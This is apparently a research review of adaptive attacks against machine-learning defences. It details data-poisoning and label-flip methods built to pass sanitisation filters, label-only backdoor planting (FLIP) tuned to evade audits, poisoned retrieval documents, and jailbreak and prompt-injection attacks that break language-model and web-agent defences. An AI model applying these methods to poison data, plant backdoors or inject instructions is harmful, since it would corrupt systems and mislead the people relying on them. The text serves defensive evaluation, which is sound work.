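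In the twenty-point example, suppose a coin toss sets the filter's cut-off to either 4 or 2, and the attacker can flip two points. An attacker who knows the result of the toss flips points 12 and 13 when the cut-off is 4, for an error of 15%, and points 11 and 12 when it is 2, for an error of 10%, so the average error is 12.5%. An attacker who must choose without knowing the result does best by flipping points 11 and 12, which gives an error of 10% with either cut-off. Hiding the result therefore lowers the average error by 2.5 percentage points. If the attacker can flip four points, hiding the result makes no difference, because flipping points 11 to 14 is the best attack against both cut-offs.

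Random choices protect a learner only to the extent that the best attack depends on them. One defence against evasion randomly resized each image and added a random border before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they considered an attack over a wider range of the random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues optimised each altered image over the whole distribution of resizings and borders. They reduced accuracy to 0% without knowing which resizing and border the defence would draw.

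A recent defence against false labels shows how to state the exception and how much it can leave untested. In *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) briefly train three small networks, called proxies, on the contaminated data. Each proxy ranks all the training examples from easiest to hardest, and mislabelled examples tend to rank among the hardest in all three. The pruning version of the defence drops the examples with the highest and lowest average ranks and trains on the middle quarter.

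In one experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, 25% of the labels were false. Training on a random quarter of the data gave 74.7% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for the quarter that the defence selected. Only 3.6% of the labels in the selected quarter were false.

Horváth and colleagues chose these flips with a fixed classifier. They trained a separate network on clean data, found the examples with the largest gradients, and gave them random wrong labels. They also tried to evade their own defence by flipping the examples on which that kind of network was least stable during training. A related version of the defence, which changes how often training visits each example, still reached 87.4% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for ordinary training. The researchers designed this second attack with the defence in mind, but they still chose the flips using a single network trained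 beforehand and did not search for them using the defended learner.

Horváth and colleagues assume that the attacker fixes the false labels before the defender draws the proxies. They state explicitly that their threat model excludes attackers who have access to the actual proxies or who optimise through the process that trains them, and that they did not test the defence against such attackers.

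A defender can keep the proxies out of attackers' reach by training the proxies with fresh random seeds after collecting the labels. Most of the experiments reused three fixed seeds, which would be unwise in deployment, but a check with freshly trained proxies gave almost the same accuracy (86.0%). However, an attacker needs no secret information to optimise through the training process. An attacker who has read the paper can train similar proxies, find flips that tend to receive middling ranks, and submit those. Simulating the proxies would take little compute, since they add only 2% to 4% to that needed for training.

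Such an attacker would also target the assumption behind the main results, that false labels mostly have larger losses than correct ones. How well the defence would work against such an attack is unknown. An adaptive test would average the damage over many freshly drawn proxies, as in the formula for an attacker who has to commit.

### What happened to defences against altered inputs

Evasion attacks make small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers who study these attacks began to insist on adaptive tests after a series of proposed defences failed. Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods for detecting such images, from seven papers, and defeated them all.

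One of the detectors caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker did not know that it existed. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same kind of attack at the network with the detector built in, every attempt succeeded, with changes to the images only about 10% larger on average. Testing only against the unaware attacker would have made this detector look like one of the best defences available. But six of the ten detectors did worse than their designers had believed even on that easier test.

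A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. An attacker normally uses the gradient to find small changes to an image that will mislead the classifier. These seven defences made the gradient useless for this, but such changes still existed, and an attacker could find them by approximating the gradient or averaging over the defence's random choices. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

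Their attacks did not invalidate the claims made for adversarial training, which trains the classifier on altered images. A classifier trained this way kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Adaptive testing can therefore distinguish between defences as well as discredit them.

Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs that a search is failing. One is that random sampling finds harmful changes when the gradient-based search does not. Another is that the attack does not fully succeed even with no limit on the size of the change. The first sign applies directly to label flips, where random flips should never beat an optimised search. The second needs more care, because a defence with trusted information can cap the damage at any budget, as the filter on the twenty points does.

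The 2019 checklist turned these lessons into rules, including one that the attacker should know how the defence works. It describes adaptive attacks as giving an upper bound on robustness, or equivalently a lower bound on the worst possible damage.

By 2020, many researchers were including adaptive attacks in their papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen published defences whose designers had all tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The inequality T ≤ A assumes an exact search, so it need not hold for the results designers report. A designer who makes only a half-hearted adaptive attack can easily report less damage than a good baseline attack would cause.

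### The same pattern in language models

Much of this history has repeated itself with defences for language models. Some are designed to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful material its developer meant to block. Others are for prompt injections, in which someone plants instructions in a document or web page the model will read.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports tests of twelve such defences. Most of the original evaluations had reused fixed lists of known attacks or run general-purpose searches with little computing power, and the majority had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of automated search, tuned to each defence, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against two of the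 defences, a standard set of attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the tuned search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues note that others have found similar failures in several areas, including defences against poisoning and backdoors.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) compares fixed and defence-aware attackers on the same tasks, which AI agents carry out on websites. The fixed attacker used one prepared page for each case. The defence-aware attacker had a description of the defence and up to ten rounds of feedback. Averaged over the defences, the defence-aware attacker succeeded 91.87% of the time against agents that see only screenshots and 91.99% against agents that also receive a list of the page's interactive elements.

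Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed attacker, who succeeded at least 87% of the time in most configurations, so these averages do not mean that attacks usually succeeded because the attacker knew the defence. The largest rise was against SnapGuard, a detector that reads screenshots. On the agents with the element list, the fixed attacker succeeded 15.9% of the time, and the attacker who knew the defence succeeded 80.6% of the time.

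The defence-aware attacker had both the description and extra rounds of search, so the 65-point rise in success against SnapGuard combines their effects. Three other detectors raised no alarms on the fixed attacker's pages, so there was nothing to evade, but success against them still rose by 5 to 7 points. If extra search alone adds about that much, most of the rise against SnapGuard came from adapting to the defence.

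Zhang and colleagues also retrained another of the detectors on their attack pages. The attack success rate on the fixed pages fell from 87.0% to 0% for the agents with the element list, and from 91.5% to 0% for the others. The retrained detector also raised false alarms on 76.7% and 38.9% of harmless pop-ups, respectively. By Athalye and colleagues' definition, the attacker constructs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, and any later change to the defence requires a new attack. The fixed pages predate the retrained detector, so the 0% is a baseline result and the detector still needs an adaptive test.

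## Building an attack against a known data filter

Unlike the filter on the twenty points, most data sanitisation filters learn what a normal example looks like from training data that may already contain poison. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) showed how to attack such filters when the attacker knows their design. Adding 3% poisoned messages to a set of Enron emails raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%, whichever of five filters screened the data.

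### Five suspicion scores

The defender receives a training set of n clean examples and εn poisoned ones, and cannot tell which are which. The defender gives every example a suspicion score, discards the 5% of each class with the highest scores, and trains a linear SVM on the rest. Koh and colleagues tested five ways of computing the score.

| Filter | Suspicion score |
|---|---|
| Class centre | distance from the average of all examples with the same label |
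| Slab | the same distance, but measured only along the line joining the two class centres |
| Training loss | loss under a classifier trained on the whole mixed set |
| Low-rank residual | the part of the example that the main patterns in the data cannot reproduce |
| Nearest neighbours | distance to the fifth-nearest training example |

For a point x with label y, the class-centre score is ‖x − c_y‖ and the slab score is |(c₊ − c₋)·(x − c_y)|, where c₊ and c₋ are the two class centres and c_y is the centre for label y. The slab score measures displacement only along the direction that separates the two centres.

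These filters discard more examples than the attacker adds. The Enron training set has 4,137 clean emails, so a 3% budget allows 124 poisoned ones, while the filter removes about 213. If the filter's score ranked the poisoned emails as most suspicious, the filter would remove nearly all of them.

### The filter inside the attacker's problem

Let C be the clean training set and P the poison. The attacker's problem is now:

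choose εn examples P to maximise the test error of f,
where f is the classifier trained on the examples in C ∪ P that the filter keeps,
and the filter computes its scores from C ∪ P

Each candidate P changes both the filter and the classifier, and no practical method solves the problem exactly. Koh and colleagues simplify it by assuming that the filter discards no clean examples and by replacing test error with test loss, which changes gradually. The first assumption slightly favours the defender, since a cleverer attacker might get the filter to discard useful clean examples. The attacker then has to find the most damaging poison that passes the filter.

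Some filters are easy to pass if the poisoned messages are tightly grouped. Six identical messages each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter classes them as normal, however strange they are. A group can also become one of the main patterns that the low-rank filter looks for. Grouping also encourages the classifier to fit the poison, because fitting one message in a group fits them all and lowers their training loss.

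The attacker loses almost nothing by grouping poisoned examples into copies of a few points. A poisoned example that misses its SVM threshold affects the weights in proportion to its features, so ten such examples in one class have the same effect on the weights as ten copies of their average. If the filter's allowed region for that class is convex (it contains every point between any two of its points), the average is allowed too. Koh and colleagues prove that, with a fixed filter of this kind, copies of two points, one per class, can reproduce the effect of any poison on a two-class SVM. The proof allows fractional numbers of copies. The attacker can add a little random noise to each copy so that a defender can't remove them by deleting exact duplicates.

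The class-centre and slab filters are harder to evade by grouping, because 3% of the data cannot move a class centre far, so the attacker adds the filter's rule to the search as a constraint, such as ‖x − c_y‖ ≤ τ, where τ is the cut-off. The centres move so little that the attacker can compute them once from clean data. Updating them during the search raised the error on Enron by only a few points.

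Word counts in emails must be whole numbers, so the attack first allows fractions and then rounds them at random. For example, 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 30% and 0 otherwise. Rounding can scatter a group of messages or push a message past the cut-off, so Koh and colleagues repeat each rounded message two or three times and constrain the expected distance after rounding.

### Three approximate attacks

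The influence attack starts from training examples with flipped labels and moves their features step by step. At each step it trains the classifier and estimates how the test loss would change if a poisoned example x moved slightly:

change in test loss per unit of movement = −g · H⁻¹ · m

Here g is the gradient of the test loss, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and m measures how moving x changes its effect on the weights. The attack moves x in the direction that raises the test loss, then returns it to the nearest point the filter allows. It produces poisoned examples grouped around two locations. Computing with H is slow, and the search can stop at a set that no small movement makes more damaging, even though it is far from the most damaging set possible.

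The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum, starts from the classifier that the attacker wants the defender to learn. Koh and colleagues call this classifier's weights decoy parameters. A good decoy makes many mistakes on the test set but still fits the clean training data fairly well, because otherwise a small amount of poison could not make it the best fit. They find candidates by training on the clean data plus repeated copies of test examples with false labels, varying which examples they copy and how many times. This gave 48 usable decoys for Enron.

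With the decoy θ fixed, the attack looks for allowed poison that satisfies

(pull of the clean data at θ) + (pull of the poison at θ) + (pull towards small weights at θ) = 0

The first and third terms are known numbers. For an SVM, this leaves a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. The attacker solves it once for each of seven ways to divide the poison between the classes. The output is a location for each class and the number of copies to place there. The poison does not have to reach the decoy exactly, and aiming for a very bad classifier and falling short sometimes did more damage than reaching a milder one.

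The min-max attack replaces the test loss with the loss on the whole mixed training set. At each step it finds the allowed example that the current classifier fits worst, adds it to the poison, and updates the classifier. An older version of this attack could raise the total loss with poison that the classifier never learned to fit, which left the clean examples unharmed and made the poison easy for a loss filter to spot. Koh and colleagues therefore require each poisoned example to have low loss under a decoy. Such examples pull the classifier towards the decoy and look normal once it gets there.

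Min-max chooses the label of each poisoned example as it runs, so it also works with more than two classes. On ten-digit MNIST, it raised the error from 7.5% to at least 13.7% against the two filters reported. But it assumes that the test data resemble the training data, whereas the other two attacks can target any set of test examples.

### What 3% poison did

The table gives results with 3% added poison and filter rules computed once from clean data. The times are for reaching 17% error on Enron. IMDB is a set of film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative.

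| Attack | Input besides the data and filter rules | Time | Enron error | IMDB error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 2.9% | 11.9% |
| Influence | starting examples | 286 minutes | 18.3% | too slow to run |
| KKT | decoys | 27 seconds | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Min-max | decoys | 28 minutes | 23.7% | 29.2% |

Each error is the lowest across the five filters. Koh and colleagues built one set of poisoned data to pass all five, then ran each filter on it separately. An attacker who knew which single filter was in use could ignore the other four and might do more damage.

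None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. The standard gradient attack never pushed the Enron error above 10%, even when they restricted it to allowed examples. The older min-max attack reached 10.0% against the training-loss filter. Both figures are well above the 2.9% error without an attack, but an evaluator who used only these attacks would have missed more than half of the damage.

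A rise of 21 points from 3% poison is possible because an SVM's loss on a single example has no upper limit, so the threshold learner's limit of two errors per flip does not apply. Koh and colleagues note that if a learner could minimise mistakes directly, an attacker with a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1−ε) to its training error, or about 3 points here.

### Low-loss poison and regularisation

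A loss filter works only if the classifier fits poisoned examples badly. Isolated errors do fit badly, but the filter measures loss with a classifier that has already learned from the poison. On the twenty points, the retrained threshold learner fits false labels at 11 to 14 perfectly, so a filter that discarded the worst-fitting examples would not single them out.

Stronger regularisation, which keeps the weights smaller during training, generally raised test error under attack when the class-centre filter was in place, even though it limits the influence of any one example. Koh and colleagues built their attacks for a regularisation strength of 0.09 and varied the defender's strength from 0.009 to 0.9. At 0.009, the influence attack caused less than 10% error, but min-max still caused 22%. They explain that small weights make it harder to fit both the poison and the clean data, so the classifier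 fits some clean examples worse. Stronger regularisation could still help the training-loss filter, which then caught poison that the changed classifier no longer fitted.

Other wrong guesses about training could also weaken the attacks. When the defender made only one pass over the data, or used logistic regression's loss, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the training-loss filter removed much of the damage. A test can therefore make this filter look stronger than it is if the attacker knows the filter but guesses wrong about the learner.

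The results come almost entirely from linear classifiers, for which training reliably finds the best fit. They also vary with the data. The influence attack raised the error on pictures of dogs and fish from 1% to 8% but barely affected a task of telling the digit 1 from 7, which is consistent with limits that Steinhardt, Koh and Liang proved in 2017. Koh and colleagues also let the attacker see the test set they used to measure the damage. A spammer cannot see next month's mail and would have to use a similar sample, which might weaken the attack.

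The main limit on applying these results to label flips is that this attacker adds examples and chooses their features. Koh and colleagues tried a label-only version on Enron, using alfa to select test examples, flip their labels and add them to the training set. With only the class-centre filter in place, 3% of such examples raised the error by 2 points, compared with 15 to 20 points for the new attacks. They conclude that control over labels alone gives an attacker little power. One heuristic on one data set is weak evidence for that, and the test left every correct training label in place, while flipping labels in the training set would remove some of them.

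### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) proposed a defence that corrects suspicious labels instead of discarding examples. It finds each training example's k nearest neighbours and gives the example their most common label if the share of neighbours with that label is at least η. Paudice and colleagues expected damaging flips to lie far from the decision boundary, among neighbours that still have the true label.

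The relabelling defence was tested on linear classifiers for breast cancer, handwritten digits and spam, with 100 training examples each. The attack flips one label at a time. To choose each flip, it tries flipping every remaining example, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that most increases the loss on a separate validation set. Choosing 20 flips this way takes 1,810 training runs. Without the defence, these flips multiplied the error by 2.8 on breast cancer, 6.0 on digits and 4.5 on spam. With relabelling, the error stayed close to its clean level on breast cancer and spam and was slightly higher on digits.

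Paudice and colleagues aimed their attack only at the undefended learner, so they tested whether it transfers to the defended one. Their published algorithm retrains on the flipped labels at every step, without relabelling them first. They list the learning algorithm, its loss, the features and the training data as known to the attacker, but do not list the defence. They leave attackers who try to avoid detection or coordinate their flips to future work.

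The twenty-point example shows what such an attacker could gain. Suppose the defender relabels a point when at least three of its four nearest neighbours agree on the other label. The four flips that most damage the undefended learner are at points 14 to 17. Because these points are neighbours of one another, no point has three neighbours that contradict its label, so the defence changes nothing and the error is still 35%.

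Flipping the labels of points 15 to 18 does more damage. Three of point 20's four nearest neighbours (16, 17, 18 and 19) are now labelled negative, as are three of point 19's. The defence therefore relabels both correct points as negative, giving the attacker two extra flips. The best-fitting threshold becomes 20.5, which labels everything negative and gets half the points wrong. Without the defence, these four flips have no effect when ties go to the threshold nearest 10.5.

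Paudice and colleagues used a lower η and chose k on trusted validation data, which might have ruled out this setting. But the weakness is general, because the neighbours vote with labels that the attacker may have flipped. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), an audit of backdoors planted by changing only labels, the attacker can choose flips using the defender's score, under which clustered flips make one another look less suspicious.

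### Adversarial training against label flips

Bal and colleagues proposed a defence called FLORAL, which exposes an SVM to new label flips while it trains. In each round, a simulated attacker lists the examples that most influence the SVM's boundary and flips the labels of a random half of them. The SVM takes one training step on the altered labels, and the attacker then updates the list for the next round. This is meant to keep the boundary from depending heavily on any small group of labels.

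Bal and colleagues compared FLORAL with several other methods, including nearest-neighbour relabelling. The table gives final accuracy on the interlocking crescents and on film reviews. For the reviews, the SVMs used RoBERTa features.

| Classifier | Crescents, no flips | Crescents, 25% flipped | Reviews, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 96.8% | 71.7% | 85.8% |
| SVM with relabelling | 88.1% | 72.1% | 70.6% |
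| FLORAL | 96.6% | 76.8% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa alone | – | – | 77.2% |

FLORAL scored about five points higher than the ordinary SVM on the crescents. On the reviews it beat RoBERTa by nine points, but almost all of that gain comes from replacing RoBERTa's final layer with an ordinary SVM. Relabelling lowered the score on the clean crescents by nearly nine points and left the review classifier far worse than an undefended SVM.

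FLORAL's defence includes an attacker that sees the current model and adapts to it in every round, but the attacks used in the evaluation did not adapt to FLORAL. Bal and colleagues chose the flips for their main tests using other models, and none of the published attacks they also tried, including the one by Paudice and colleagues, runs FLORAL during its search. They acknowledge that the defence may perform differently under other attacks.

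An adaptive test would choose which of the original labels to flip, run all of FLORAL's rounds on the result, and use the final error to choose better flips. FLORAL draws half of its candidates at random, so each set of flips would need several runs. The five-point gain on the crescents was measured against flips chosen for another classifier, and such a search could reduce it.

### Stealth without knowing the defence

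An attacker who does not know which defence is in use can still try to make poisoned examples look normal. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attacker against regression models, which predict a number, such as a house price, instead of a class. The attacker knows the training data and the model, and can change both the features and the target numbers of the poisoned examples.

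The search maximises

α × (damage to the undefended model) − (1−α) × (risk of detection)

after putting the two terms on a similar scale. With α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and with α = 0.1 mostly about stealth. For one poisoned example at a vertical distance e from the clean regression line, the risk is proportional to

(e² − s²)²

where s is the typical distance of clean examples from the line. The risk is zero when e = s or e = −s. The penalty therefore draws poison to an ordinary distance from the line, where a filter that looks for large errors has little reason to reject it, but where many such examples on one side can still tilt the line.

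Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured each defence by its gain:

100% × (error without the defence − error with it) / (error without the defence)

If a defence raises the error from 0.4 to 0.5, its gain is −25%. Three established defences were tested on four data sets, with poison making up as much as 45% of the training data. At α = 0.1, most of the defences had a negative gain. Even at α = 1, some helped only when poison was below about 15% and did harm above that.

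One of these defences, TRIM, repeatedly fits the model and keeps the examples with the smallest errors. Once enough poison has moved the fitted line, clean examples can have larger errors than poisoned ones, so TRIM discards the clean examples instead. The settings may also have contributed, because defences that need a rejection rate discarded 40% of the training data at every budget. When 10% of the data is poison, this removes at least a third of the clean examples.

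The stealthy attack is only a baseline, but it is strong evidence against the defences it defeated, since the worst adaptive attack would do at least as much damage. The same paper introduces a new defence, BayesClean, which rejects examples that fall too far outside the model's range of uncertainty. BayesClean beat most of the other defences once poison exceeded 20% to 30%, but the evidence for it is weaker because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested it with the same stealthy attack, which they had not designed to evade it.

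## What results from baseline attacks leave out

The evidence for FLORAL, BayesClean and nearest-neighbour relabelling comes from attacks that did not take those defences into account. It is hard to tell how much such evidence leaves out, because researchers seldom test the same defence against both attackers who ignore it and attackers who know it. In October 2026, Arnab Dey and Mohammad Mahfuzul Islam made this comparison in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* for audits that look for the label flips behind a backdoor. They tested the audits against an attacker who ignored the audit and one who had a copy of its code.

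### A backdoor planted by label flips alone

Most backdoor attacks change training images as well as their labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that changing only the labels can be enough. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label trucks as deer whenever a faint wave pattern covers the picture. In the paper's method, FLIP, the attacker first trains several networks on data with an ordinary backdoor, in which some trucks carry the pattern and the label "deer", and saves each network's weights at many points during training.

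Next, the attacker searches for labels that would make clean images push the weights in the same direction. During this search a label can be a mixture, such as 70% truck and 30% deer. From saved weights θ, one training step on the backdoored images leads to weights θ′, and one step on clean images with mixed labels leads to φ′. The search adjusts the mixed labels to reduce

‖θ′ − φ′‖² / ‖θ′ − θ‖²

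If this difference were zero at every step, training on the relabelled clean images would reproduce the backdoored network exactly. The search only has to calculate how labels affect one training step at a time, so it doesn't have to run the whole training procedure for every trial. Finally, the attacker flips the labels of the images whose mixed label most favours a wrong class over the correct one.

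Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of its ten classes. The table gives their averages over ten runs for ResNet-32, a common image network.

| Labels flipped | Share of training set | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.1% | 92.4% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 92.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 92.1% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
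| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 89.9% |

Planting a working backdoor took roughly ten times as many flips when the trucks relabelled as deer were chosen at random. Dey and Islam repeated FLIP with 1,500 flips and got a success rate of 99.7%.

An attack with a 3% budget can affect a much larger share of a single class. FLIP may flip any image to any class, but its choices cluster. When the aim was to make the network label dogs as cats, 1,416 of the 1,500 flipped images were dogs, or 28% of all the dog images. All but one of the flipped images were labelled "cat", so about 23% of the images labelled "cat" were not cats.

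Crowd workers who supply 3% of the labels under random assignment would handle only about 150 dogs. They could make these 1,416 flips only if they chose their own images or had access to the finished label database.

### Two audits and a retraining test

The defender in these experiments has the images and their labels but no trusted examples. An audit gives each image a suspicion score, and the defender deletes the highest-scoring images. The audits compare images using DINOv2, a public model trained without labels that turns each image into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar numbers.

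The neighbourhood audit finds an image's 20 nearest neighbours and scores the image by the share of them with a different label. If an image of a dog is labelled "cat" and 17 of its neighbours are labelled "dog", its score is at least 0.85. The score can take only 21 values, from 0/20 to 20/20.

The prototype audit averages the features of all images with the same label and scores each image as

(similarity to the best-matching class average) − (similarity to the average for its own label)

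An image scores zero if it matches its own label better than any other, and more than 90% of the images scored zero. False labels distort the class averages, so the main version of the audit drops the 20% of each class farthest from its average and then recalculates the average.

The choice of features strongly affected detection. Dey and Islam measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped image scores higher than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbourhood audit scored 0.967 with DINOv2 features but only 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels. That network had learned to group the relabelled dogs with cats. The same kind of network trained on clean labels gave 0.995, so the low score came from the poisoned labels rather than the network design.

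A high detection rate does not guarantee a safe classifier, so Dey and Islam also deleted the suspicious images, trained a new ResNet-32 on the rest, and measured its clean accuracy and the attack success rate.

### Results when the attacker ignores the audit

For comparison, Dey and Islam ran SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommend against this kind of attack. SPECTRE looks for unusual examples within each class, using features from a network trained on the poisoned data. The table gives attack success after retraining.

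| Defence | Images deleted | Trucks labelled as deer | Dogs labelled as cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 10,000 | 1.0% | 51.3% |
| Neighbourhood audit | 2,981 and 2,728 | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Prototype audit | 2,981 and 2,728 | 0.2% | 24.3% |

A network trained on clean labels also classifies 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats, so the best possible result in the last column is about 6%.

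The prototype audit did best on both attacks and deleted far less data than SPECTRE. It also raised clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.9% on the dog-to-cat data, because removing false labels also helps the classifier with ordinary images.

An evaluator who tried only the truck attack would have concluded that this audit removes the backdoor entirely, but about 24% of the attacks still succeeded on the other three class pairs that Dey and Islam tested. They attribute the difference to the number of images that could take the false label without looking out of place, meaning that at least half of an image's neighbours already carry that label. This was true of 265 dog images for the label "cat" but of no truck images for "deer". Of the 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, 29 have no such images, but the researchers trained classifiers for only one of these, so the explanation rests on a single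 case.

### When better detection gives a worse classifier

Confident Learning, a standard method for finding mislabelled examples, had a slightly higher AUROC than the prototype audit on the dog-to-cat attack (0.959 against 0.951), but choosing it for that reason would have produced a much less safe classifier. After the defender deleted the same number of images with each method, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning and about 25% with the prototype audit.

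AUROC covers the whole ranking of 50,000 images, but the defender deletes only about the top 5%. Two audits can be equally good at placing ordinary images near the bottom and still differ greatly in how many flips they place at the top. A related measure, AUPRC, gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and the prototype audit scored 0.727 on it, against 0.353.

AUPRC can also mislead, though the evidence is weaker. A variant of the neighbourhood audit had a better AUPRC than the original on both attacks but left their success rates about 3 points higher. That difference could be chance, since success rates for the prototype audit varied by about as much between training runs.

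Even the number of flips caught is an unreliable measure of protection. The neighbourhood audit deleted 67.7% of the flips in the dog-to-cat attack, but about 480 remained, and the attack still worked more than half the time. The security curve for FLIP is steep at small budgets, so a defence can remove most of the poison and still leave enough for the attack to work.

### An attacker with a copy of the audit

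To attack an audit, Dey and Islam kept FLIP's estimate of how useful each flip would be and added a limit on suspicion:

choose the set of flips with the highest total usefulness,
such that every flipped image has a suspicion score of at most τ

The attacker computes the scores with the defender's code. Clustered flips shield one another, so the attacker repeats the selection three times, each time using the labels from the previous round.

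In the dog-to-cat attack, the attacker chose flips to evade the prototype audit, which found only 1.4% of them. The neighbourhood audit found 58.5% of the same flips, but this comparison favours it because the attacker had not tried to evade it. A fairer comparison is how many flips could evade each audit when the attacker targets it. At the same stealth limit, the attacker could place 579 flips below the prototype threshold but only 5 below the neighbourhood threshold. Dey and Islam attribute the difference to the neighbourhood audit's coarse score, which gives the attacker few small improvements to exploit.

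So the audit that looked better in the baseline test was much easier to evade. A defender might respond by switching to the audit the attacker did not target. Dey and Islam tested this by deleting the 5% of images that each audit ranked most suspicious and retraining. The last row of the table repeats the results for ordinary FLIP, with slightly more images deleted.

| How the attacker chose the flips | Success after neighbourhood audit | Success after prototype audit |
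|---|---|---|
| To evade the neighbourhood audit | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| To evade the prototype audit | 22.2% | 24.2% |
| Ordinary FLIP | 53.6% | 24.3% |

Switching audits made the result 2 points worse in one case and 2 points better in the other. Three training runs are too few to tell the improvement from chance. The neighbourhood audit caught 45.0% of the flips aimed at the prototype audit, while the prototype audit caught 28.4%, but the retrained classifiers were almost equally vulnerable.

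The last row also changes how to interpret the reversal, because the flips that evaded the prototype audit did no more harm than ordinary FLIP, and those that evaded the neighbourhood audit did far less. An attacker facing the neighbourhood audit would do better by not trying to evade it, since the attack would still succeed 53.6% of the time after losing two-thirds of the flips.

An attacker who stays below the limit can't use many of the most useful flips. Deleting images lowered the success rate of the evasive attacks by only 4 to 5 percentage points, so these attacks must have succeeded less than 30% of the time even with no defence, compared with 94.7% for ordinary FLIP.

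Based on the most harmful attacks found so far, the worst-case rate of dogs labelled as cats is at least 53.6% with the neighbourhood audit and at least about 24% with the prototype audit. The prototype audit still does better by this measure. The audits' ranking reverses for detection, but nobody has yet shown that it reverses for harm.

A stronger attack might give a different result. This attacker chose which labels to flip but not what to change them to, and did not retrain the backdoored networks with the stealth limit in place. The search also optimised for evasion and estimated usefulness rather than for success after deletion and retraining. Dey and Islam acknowledge the restrictions on their attacker and do not claim that their audits withstand adaptive attacks.

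The experiments also cover only one dataset, one network design, one working trigger and one budget. DINOv2 suits CIFAR-10 well enough that labelling the test images by their nearest neighbours alone gives 96.3% accuracy. Both audits depend on neighbourhoods that might not form for medical scans or satellite images.

### Evading a defence and doing harm

In federated learning, an attack that flips only some labels can evade a defence without achieving anything. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained a shared CIFAR-10 classifier across 20 clients, 8 of them hostile. The hostile clients swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as planes and cars. When they swapped every label they held, accuracy without a defence fell to 44.2%.

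The hostile clients then flipped only half or a quarter of their labels to attract less attention. LFighter, an existing defence that looks for unusual changes to the network's final layer, found only 46% of these clients when they flipped half their labels and 17% when they flipped a quarter.

| Share of hostile clients' labels flipped | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, LFighter | Accuracy, AntiFLipper |
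|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.9% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| 25% | 73.6% | 72.3% | 72.1% |

LFighter did badly at detecting hostile clients, while AntiFLipper, which Rahman and colleagues designed, caught them all. But the attack was so weak that ordinary training was slightly more accurate than either defence. AntiFLipper lost a little accuracy because it discarded the hostile clients' correctly labelled images along with the flipped ones.

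In another of their experiments, evasion did matter. AntiFLipper relies on each client to report how accurately the shared model predicts its labels, and hostile clients can lie. When they lied and the clients held very different mixes of classes, AntiFLipper detected only 1 of 24 liars over three runs. Accuracy was 43.1%, no better than the 43.8% without a defence, whereas undefended training with no attackers reached 57.6%. Accuracy varied by about 10 points between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the defence clearly gave no protection.

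An attacker can gain by evading a defence even if the evasion weakens the attack. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a three-layer defence for language models that look up documents before answering. The attacker adds false documents to the collection the model searches. A published version of this attack succeeded 79% of the time without the defence and 1% with it. The researchers then changed only the formatting, so that the documents had plausible titles and no longer opened with an exact copy of the question. All 500 of the reformatted documents got past the first layer.

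The disguise weakened the reformatted documents, which succeeded only 56% of the time without a defence but 62% of the time with the defence in place. The later layers did not help because they relied on the same retrieved documents, most of which were now false.

### Poison chosen at random

An attack designed without knowledge of the defence can also be weak for other reasons. Many tests of backdoors in language models fix the number of poisoned examples and choose them at random. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this understates the risk. In three experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples the attacker chose to poison.

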